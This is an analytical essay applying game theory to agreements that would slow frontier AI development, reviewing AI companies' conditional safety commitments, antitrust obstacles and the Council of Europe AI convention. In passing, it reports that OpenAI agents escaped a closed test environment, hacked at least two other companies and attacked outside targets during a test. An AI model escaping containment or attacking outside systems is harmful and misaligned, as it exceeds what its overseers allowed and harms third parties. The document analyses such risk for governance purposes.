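Emission cuts add up, so a treaty that covers most emitters still does some good. If any one developer could build a system that escapes human control, restraint by the others might achieve nothing. Suppose that each of five developers loses 1 by holding back and gains 3 only if all five hold back. A full agreement then gives each a net gain of 2. If one stays out, the other four would each lose 1 by holding back, so they abandon restraint too and everyone gets zero.

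A participation threshold of five is credible in this case. Four developers would each lose 1 by going ahead without the fifth, so they have no reason to drop the threshold, unlike the nine parties in the linear example, who would gain by going ahead without the tenth.

The clause is still useful because it is also an equilibrium for nobody to hold back, and the clause removes the risk of holding back when others don't. Without it, a developer that held back would lose 1 if any of the other four failed to follow. If it expected each of them to follow with the same independent probability, that probability would have to be at least 76% for restraint to be worthwhile.

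A full agreement can hold even if the benefit is not strictly all-or-nothing. If restraint by four developers still brought everyone 1.5, those four would continue without the fifth. But the fifth would still sign, because it would get 2 inside the agreement and only 1.5 outside. It would stay out only if the other four could produce a benefit of more than 2 without it.

All of this assumes that the others notice a departure. Let T be the payoff to a signatory that breaks away secretly while the other four keep their word. It will break away if T is more than the 2 it gets by complying. If being ahead were worth nothing, T would be zero, because the developer would save its cost of 1 but lose the benefit of 3. A large enough prize for leading could raise T well above 2. If inspectors caught the developer before it gained anything, it would get zero. To deter it, they would need at least a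 60% chance of catching it if T were 5, and 90% if T were 20. Barrett argued that participation is a harder problem than compliance, but with these payoffs compliance is harder.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In Caparrós and Finus's version, each party chooses how much to contribute, and everyone's benefit depends on the smallest contribution. Identical parties need no treaty, because each will match the others at the level that is best for all. If the parties differ, the least interested one sets the level for everyone, and an agreement helps only if the others pay it to contribute more. With suitable payments, even an agreement among all the parties can be stable.

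But free riding can return when developers pay a reluctant one to hold back. Suppose one of the five developers doubts the danger and expects a benefit of 0.5 instead of 3. It would lose 0.5 by holding back. Any one of the other four could cover that loss alone and still come out 1.5 ahead, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### An uncertain tipping point

Even if all developers sign, they must still decide how far AI may advance. The danger might begin at a particular level of capability, the tipping point, and much depends on whether the developers know where it is. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) examined this question for climate change by adding a tipping point to the quadratic model.

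In one example, 20 countries each gain 1 from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. If total cuts fall short of 600 units, a catastrophe costs each country X. Each country must cut 30 units to prevent it, but would cut only one if it considered gradual damage alone. Prevention is worthwhile for the group if X is at least 50. It is self-enforcing if X is at least 421, because a country that cut one unit instead of 30 would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 from the extra gradual damage, so its loss from the catastrophe must outweigh the difference.

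Above that level, a treaty can keep all 20 countries cooperating fully. It can even reverse the usual advantage of staying out. If X is 500 and one country leaves, the other 19 can cut slightly less and rely on that country to prevent the catastrophe. The country that left would then cut 32.6 units, more than the 30 it would have cut as a member.

In this model, uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference, because countries respond to the expected loss, but uncertainty about the location of the tipping point matters a great deal. When countries know the location, any shortfall brings the whole loss. When they know only a range, each unit that a country leaves undone adds a little to the chance of catastrophe, and the country may accept that added risk.

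Barrett's figures for the loss that would keep every country in line seem too high, however. In the test that the paper describes, each country takes the others' cuts as given. Suppose that the tipping point could be anywhere from 590 to 610 with equal probability, and that every country cuts 30.5 units to be safe. By cutting slightly less, a country saves 29.5 for each unit and raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 20. A loss of 590 is enough to deter that, far below Barrett's 8,703. The same calculation for a wider range gives the last line of the table:

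| Tipping point | Loss that makes prevention worthwhile for the group | Loss that keeps every country in line, by Barrett's figures | The same, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 421 | 421 |
| 590–610 | 55 | 8,703 | 590 |
| 550–650 | 78 | 9,923 | 3,150 |

According to the recalculated figures, a little uncertainty does limited harm. But when the range is wide, the loss must be about 40 times as large as one that would justify prevention for the group, so Barrett's main conclusion still holds.

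Experiments show a similar pattern. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2012), 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and announced how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

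When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the number was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, average contributions fell from about 151 chips to 77. Nine groups out of ten were then certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. Uncertainty about both the number and the loss led to much the same result.

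The players facing an uncertain tipping point proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips compared with 152 when the tipping point was known. They pledged nearly 16 chips each but contributed fewer than eight. Both failures with a known tipping point happened because one player contributed far less than pledged, which shows how fragile an agreement can be when everyone is needed.

A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), tested how uncertain the tipping point could be before players stopped cooperating. Holding back one expensive chip saves a player €0.95, net of the €0.05 it would have returned. If the possible tipping points span ten chips, holding one back raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an expected cost of €1.50. If they span 20 chips, the expected cost is only €0.75. Cooperation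 should therefore break down when the range is wider than about 16 chips.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

The results support the prediction, though the top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) cites evidence that players cooperate more when they face even an uncertain tipping point than when they face only gradual damage.

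Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be for people to lose control of it, and experts disagree widely. A developer that went slightly beyond an agreed limit would therefore see itself as adding only slightly to the danger, but it might gain a useful lead. Research that narrowed this uncertainty could strengthen an agreement, but judging by these experiments, it would have to narrow it a lot. An inspector could also enforce an agreed limit that has no special scientific meaning, but the other parties would then have to impose the penalty for crossing it.

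### Two firms that race or pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than a firm at full speed. While the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits; otherwise there is no danger. As in a weakest-link problem, the follower's restraint adds nothing to safety unless the leader also holds back.

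A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Both firms can race at full speed, or both can pace themselves, keeping level with safety research. Racing together makes each firm's profit grow faster than pacing together, by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. These two amounts determine what can last, depending on the rate of disaster from racing, λ. The last two columns use α = 2 and β = 1:

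| Rate of disaster, λ | What can last | If g is 0.5 | If g is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if it expects the other to race. Faster safety research favours pacing, because it reduces the growth that the firms give up. A larger β also favours pacing, because it makes joint racing less rewarding. This matches the five-developer example, where stronger competition made a full agreement easier to sustain. If safety research is already far behind at the start, the leader prefers to keep racing.

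Firms that care only about profit will pace themselves only if the danger is considerable. Suppose that racing makes profits grow by 0.2 a year more than pacing does. If the rate of disaster is constant, it must also be at least 0.2 a year for these firms to pace themselves, or roughly an 18% chance of disaster every year. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms considered the harm to society as well as their own lost profits.

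Hidden progress makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, a firm's rival sees a new system only after a delay, when the firm deploys it. A firm that has promised to pace itself can race during the delay and build a lead that its rival cannot close. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short. With g at 0.5, a constant λ of 0.9 and the paper's discount rate of 3, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.61 units of time. A racing firm could more than triple its profit in that time if its rival stood still. If λ is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09 and the possible gain to about 19%. Above the middle range, pacing can last whatever the delay, but racing together also remains an equilibrium when progress is hidden.

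Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators working inside the company. The extension may understate the need for such a commitment, because it assumes a system creates no danger before deployment. In July 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

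A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that cannot restart AI development once they stop, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and stop too. The same argument applies to more than two firms, so the number of firms matters less here than in the linear model. The stopping point may not be safe for the public, because the firms weigh the danger only against their own profits.

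The conclusion changes if firms learn slowly that a rival has stopped, because both may then keep racing until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also examined distrust, in a special case where each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, firms always race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. If it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof instead of stopping first.

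### Would two states pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that does harm C to each state. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

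Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is stable if C is at least about 1.6, so the catastrophe needs to be only about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But a mutual race is also stable until C reaches about 8.9, so between 1.6 and 8.9 each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If losing is less bad, with W at 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

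A lead changes each state's incentive to pause. If one state would win 73% of the time when both pause, it has little need to race and will join a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.4. Its rival needs the extra speed that racing gives, so it will join only once C reaches about 2.8.

This result depends on how the model defines a pause. After a mutual pause, one state still wins, probably the more capable one. The states are therefore agreeing to compete safely, which is a smaller commitment than giving up superintelligence. A lasting ban would also take away the leader's likely victory, so the leader might well refuse it.

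The result also depends on the 15% figure, which is based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper notes that such estimates are very uncertain. If racing gave the same advantage in speed but carried only a 1% risk, C would have to be about 38 for a mutual pause to be stable. The paper also predicts that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, and it does not model how a race unfolds over time.

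The paper argues that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, international summits and the creation of government safety institutes. These show growing concern but are weak evidence of what a government would give up. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

### If the danger is small or the prize is large

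People who think the danger is small may see no dilemma to solve. In the linear model, if b is low enough, even the group as a whole loses when every party restrains itself. An agreement among developers to slow down then looks like a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

Others accept some danger but think that falling behind would be worse. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, made the same objection to a moratorium, noting that Alibaba's chief executive had announced plans to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but it counts against a mutual pause only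 if China would refuse one or cheat, or if the United States would rather win than have both countries pause.

The report on hardware-enabled guarantees by Aarne and Petrie (2025) shows how much the value of winning an AI race matters. In its model, two states have an agreement worth 1 to each, and one considers secretly breaking it. Once the other finds out, both race. The agreement holds if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheater's chance of winning, is less than 1.

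| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

If the other state detects cheating immediately and the two are equally capable, the cheater's chance of winning is about 50%. Good monitoring can therefore protect the agreements in the first four rows, but not the one in the last row, where a state values winning at 5 and would prefer an open race to the agreement unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 60%. Aarne and Petrie consider a value of 1.5 or less reasonable, since states may care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. They also treat losing the race as being as bad as a catastrophe, but admit that this is probably unrealistic and that a milder view of losing would make cheating more tempting.

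Axios calls the laboratories' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any one that slows down alone risks defeat. A developer that holds back alone also does badly in the all-or-nothing example, where it loses 1. But if a developer were certain that all the others had stopped, it would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in the all-or-nothing example it would stop unless T were more than 2.

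It's impossible to tell from signatures alone which developers would carry on. In the all-or-nothing example, a developer with T at 1 signs because it wants the agreement to work, but one with T at 5 also signs, because it can gain by cheating only if the others hold back.

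## What have AI companies promised on condition that others join?

Several AI companies have said that they would hold back, or hold back further, if their rivals did too. One can read each promise as a contract by asking who must act, on what condition, who decides whether the condition is met, and what happens if it isn't. Under most of the promises so far, the company that made the promise decides whether the condition is met, and none specifies how many rivals must join.

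### Two early versions

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AI as capable as people at most valuable work. OpenAI's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It left the details to later agreements, and it would itself judge the rival's values and prospects.

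OpenAI's promise to stop depended on a rival's success, whereas the promises in the previous sections depended on a rival's restraint. A rival could make OpenAI stop only by getting ahead, so the promise gave the rival, if anything, a reason to go faster.

Alaga and Schuett proposed something closer to a treaty in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work too. All of them would resume once adequate precautions were in place. A developer that reported a problem would fall less far behind than if it stopped alone. But its rivals would have to pause because of a test that their own models had not failed, which gives them a reason to dispute the result.

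The proposal came in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, submit to a single auditor, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett warned that antitrust law could be an obstacle.

### Anthropic's policy on competitors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in making its own rules depend on its rivals' behaviour. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before the matching protections were ready. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

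Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to the recommendations alone. It describes a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

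Anthropic claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe. This goes further than the theory of free riding, in which one party's restraint is at worst useless to the others. The claim is true only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger from other developers. That may be so, but any developer can believe the same about itself.

An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

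| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic will do | Must it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
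| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic decides what counts as one. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a major cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test requires actual acceleration. It would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate constant.

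The first two scenarios leave out the most important case. Suppose Anthropic and four competitors are all close to a highly capable model, and three of the competitors have strong safety measures but the fourth does not. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but that is at its discretion.

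In effect, the second scenario sets a threshold of every competitor at the frontier, wherever it is based. Competitors count toward the threshold if they are safe enough, whether or not they have agreed to anything, so one careless developer in the United States or China would release Anthropic from its commitment.

A strict condition can discourage free riding, as it does in a minimum-participation clause, but only if enough parties make the same promise. Suppose there are five developers in the linear model, with b at 0.4 and c at 1. Three restrain themselves regardless, Anthropic will do so if all the others do, and the fifth is undecided. The fifth developer gets 1.0 if it joins. If it refuses, it loses Anthropic's restraint but still gets 1.2 from the other three, so it refuses. If one of those three made its restraint conditional too, the fifth would get only 0.8 by refusing, so it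 would join. Anthropic's promise may therefore do little until another developer makes a similar one.

### Which way does doubt count?

Anthropic's earlier commitments were also conditional, though less visibly. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's capability levels without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to act.

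Williams and Freund describe version 3.0 as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could weaken them if rivals lagged. For future protections, it now starts from a lower level and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The two rules could lead to the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, but they differ when it doesn't. Suppose it has four rivals and an 80% chance of learning what each one is doing. If all four are careful, Anthropic will have evidence about all of them only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, the new rule leaves it free to go ahead even though its condition has been met, while under the old rule it would have kept its protections. But if one of the four were careless, Anthropic would fail to notice 20% of the time, and under the old rule it would then have held back.

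So Anthropic could have made a needless sacrifice under the old rule, and it could join a needless race under the new one. It concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which scenario applies, and hopes that developers will invest in showing others how careful they are.

Its main competitors have reserved a similar freedom. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might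 depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Like Anthropic's old clause, OpenAI's makes strong safeguards the default and allows an exception when a rival is careless. All three companies kept the right to do less if others did less. Only Anthropic also listed circumstances in which its rivals' conduct would oblige it to delay.

### Who could hold Anthropic to its word?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. If Anthropic uses that argument and considers the danger from the whole industry high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this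 influenced the decision. Outsiders could then challenge a false claim about rivals, except where the company redacts the details.

A rival has no remedy if Anthropic breaks its word. Anthropic deals with its statutory duties in separate documents. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not the substance of its decisions. Anthropic can change the policy with the board's approval after consulting the trust, as long as it publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. None of the four revisions withdrew the commitments about competitors, but a rival that planned its own restraint around those commitments would have no guarantee of advance notice if Anthropic withdrew them.

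Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment drew the strongest criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund report that many people had thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Because Anthropic withdrew one promise under competitive pressure, it may find it harder to persuade rivals that it would keep another under the same pressure.

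Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved others to act, while a published report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk but justifies a release would not have the same effect. They worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. If the problem really is collective action, they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation and make more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

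They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an open admission to a commitment it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, since that would trigger expensive protections or a pause. The new policy keeps some of that incentive. If Anthropic declared a model highly capable while in the lead, it would have to delay until it could make a strong argument for safety.

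### An expected pause and a plan for pacing

In June 2026 the company's Anthropic Institute said that Anthropic would expect to slow or temporarily stop its work, as long as its closest rivals did the same and could prove it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quoted the statement and took it to mean that a market leader was prepared to halt work on its most profitable products.

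The statement only expresses an expectation, so Anthropic could keep racing without breaking its word. It doesn't specify which developers would have to pause, how many, when, or for how long. If OpenAI and Google made identical statements, all three could carry on while each waited for the others. The requirement that the pause be verifiable is more useful, because it shows what a rival would have to provide to test whether Anthropic meant it.

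In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show support inside the companies for a slowdown, but the letter does not make any company's restraint conditional on another's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited two worries: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets during a test. The essay proposed three steps:

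- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

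Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two steps need partners, and Amodei did not say how many developers or governments would be enough. In this plan, pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm that they are safe, without halting training.

The unconditional step could make later conditional ones easier. Rivals can't match a slowdown they can't see, and Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that the company had slowed down, so another developer could safely promise to do the same. This works only if evaluators are allowed to tell outsiders what they find. Anthropic would also learn nothing about its rivals until those rivals admitted evaluators too.

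Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably, but Karpf also asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. As in the two-state model in the previous section, a leader may have less to lose from a mutual slowdown than a follower, so rivals may suspect its motives even if its concern is genuine.

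Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026) replied in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing could still penalize a company, in a sense, by giving its rivals the evidence they need to end their own restraint. But no rival has yet promised any restraint that it could withdraw.

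### From promises to a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace frontier development. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic took some first steps voluntarily, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

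Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The Anthropic Institute had written in June about a temporary pause that others joined, so the two statements can be reconciled, but a rival that reads both may wonder which one would guide the company. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition depends only on the company's own beliefs, and it is hard to reconcile with the Responsible Scaling Policy's reasoning that stopping alone might make matters worse.

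Besides law, Amodei relies on a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. In the linear model, this lowers the cost of restraint instead of adding a condition. A developer whose restraint costs 1 and benefits it by 0.4 would act alone if better recruitment were worth 0.7 to it. But a hiring advantage shrinks once everyone has adopted the practice, and it is unlikely to cover the cost of delaying a major model.

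Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raised a different objection. Anthropic has to stay near the front to get other companies to improve their safety practices, but this also pushes those companies to build more capable systems faster. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

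In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, before negotiating with China, partly to show that it is serious. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Like Anthropic's old policy, this plan starts with restraint and sets conditions for ending it. This avoids the problem of everyone waiting for someone else, but the United States would lose some of its lead if nobody followed.

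### Six signatures at the White House

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

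None of these accounts mentions a participation threshold or a right to stop complying if another signatory drops out. The companies had little need for either, because the accord does not commit them to slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer that hires an auditor loses little if a competitor doesn't, so the six signatures are weak evidence of what these companies would accept if restraint put them at a competitive disadvantage.

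The accord's signatories will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If the auditors shared enough of their findings, they could supply the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's conditional commitments require. But they would audit only the signatories, and a careless developer outside the accord would still release Anthropic from its commitment to match careful competitors.

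### Would a slowdown pact be legal?

A shared agreement on the pace of AI development could solve several problems with these promises by naming the parties, setting a participation threshold and starting everyone's restraint on the same day. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits, but they treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. An agreement among rival developers to delay their best models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

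Competitors may lawfully act alike if each decides independently, but courts can infer an agreement from their conduct, so separate promises are not necessarily safer than a joint text. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), cinema operators sent eight film distributors letters that proposed the same restrictions and named all eight. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy, partly because each had reason to want the restrictions only if the others accepted them too. A developer that promises to slow down "if others do" publicly states the same kind of interdependence.

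Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The companies face less legal risk when they jointly ask for a law that would slow them all down, since American law protects joint lobbying.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs must still show that there was an agreement, and favourable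 replies to an essay are weak evidence of one. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence, which would undermine conditional promises because they work only if rivals hear them.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), meaning that it would protect the companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

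Their suspicion has some basis in economics. Suppose that racing costs each of five developers 1 unit and only moves customers between them. If all five agree to slow down, each saves 1 unit even if the technology is harmless, and customers wait longer for better products. So the developers' willingness to sign doesn't prove that they fear a catastrophe. An exemption would need limits that a cartel would dislike. It could, for instance, exclude any agreement on prices or customers and require outside proof that the developers were using the delay for safety work.

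The case for legal change rests on the concern that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint safety testing, information sharing and pooling of resources, even when these are clearly beneficial, as Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could address this without legislation by issuing guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, believes that several existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

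These milder measures suit shared tests and common evaluators better than a slowdown. Agency guidance does not bind courts or stop private plaintiffs, and a joint delay of new models is the kind of agreement those plaintiffs would challenge first. Developers would probably need an exemption or a law to agree to such a delay.

An exemption would have another advantage, which the critics' objections don't affect. It would let developers under American law sign a pact with a participation threshold and rely on a court to enforce it, as Barrett noted firms in general can do. But no developer would have to sign, and each might still prefer to stay out while the others slowed down. A law like the one Amodei outlined would also bind American developers that would have refused to sign.

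## Whom must an AI treaty include before it takes effect?

An American law cannot bind a developer in China. Restraining developers in both countries requires an agreement between states, and its negotiators must decide which states have to ratify it before it takes effect.

### A treaty that five parties can start

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including three of the organisation's member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024).

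By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China had not signed, and only the European Union had ratified. The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, and their four ratifications would be enough to meet both requirements. The convention would then be in force without any government that has a leading AI developer under its jurisdiction.

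This does little harm in a human rights treaty. A country that protects its own people from intrusive or biased AI gets most of the benefit whatever other countries do, so there is little free riding for the threshold to prevent. The harm would be greater in a treaty to slow frontier AI, because members without frontier developers would have almost nothing to hold back, and any member with one would fall behind countries outside the treaty.

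A higher threshold would not turn this convention into such a treaty. Article 3 leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even if the United States and China ratified, their developers could keep training larger models.

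The rules on joining would also make it hard to add China later. Only the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft the convention may sign it. Any other state can be invited to join only after the convention has taken effect, and only if every existing party consents. A single party could therefore block a new member, whereas outsiders can always join in the participation game.

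### Drafts built around the United States and China

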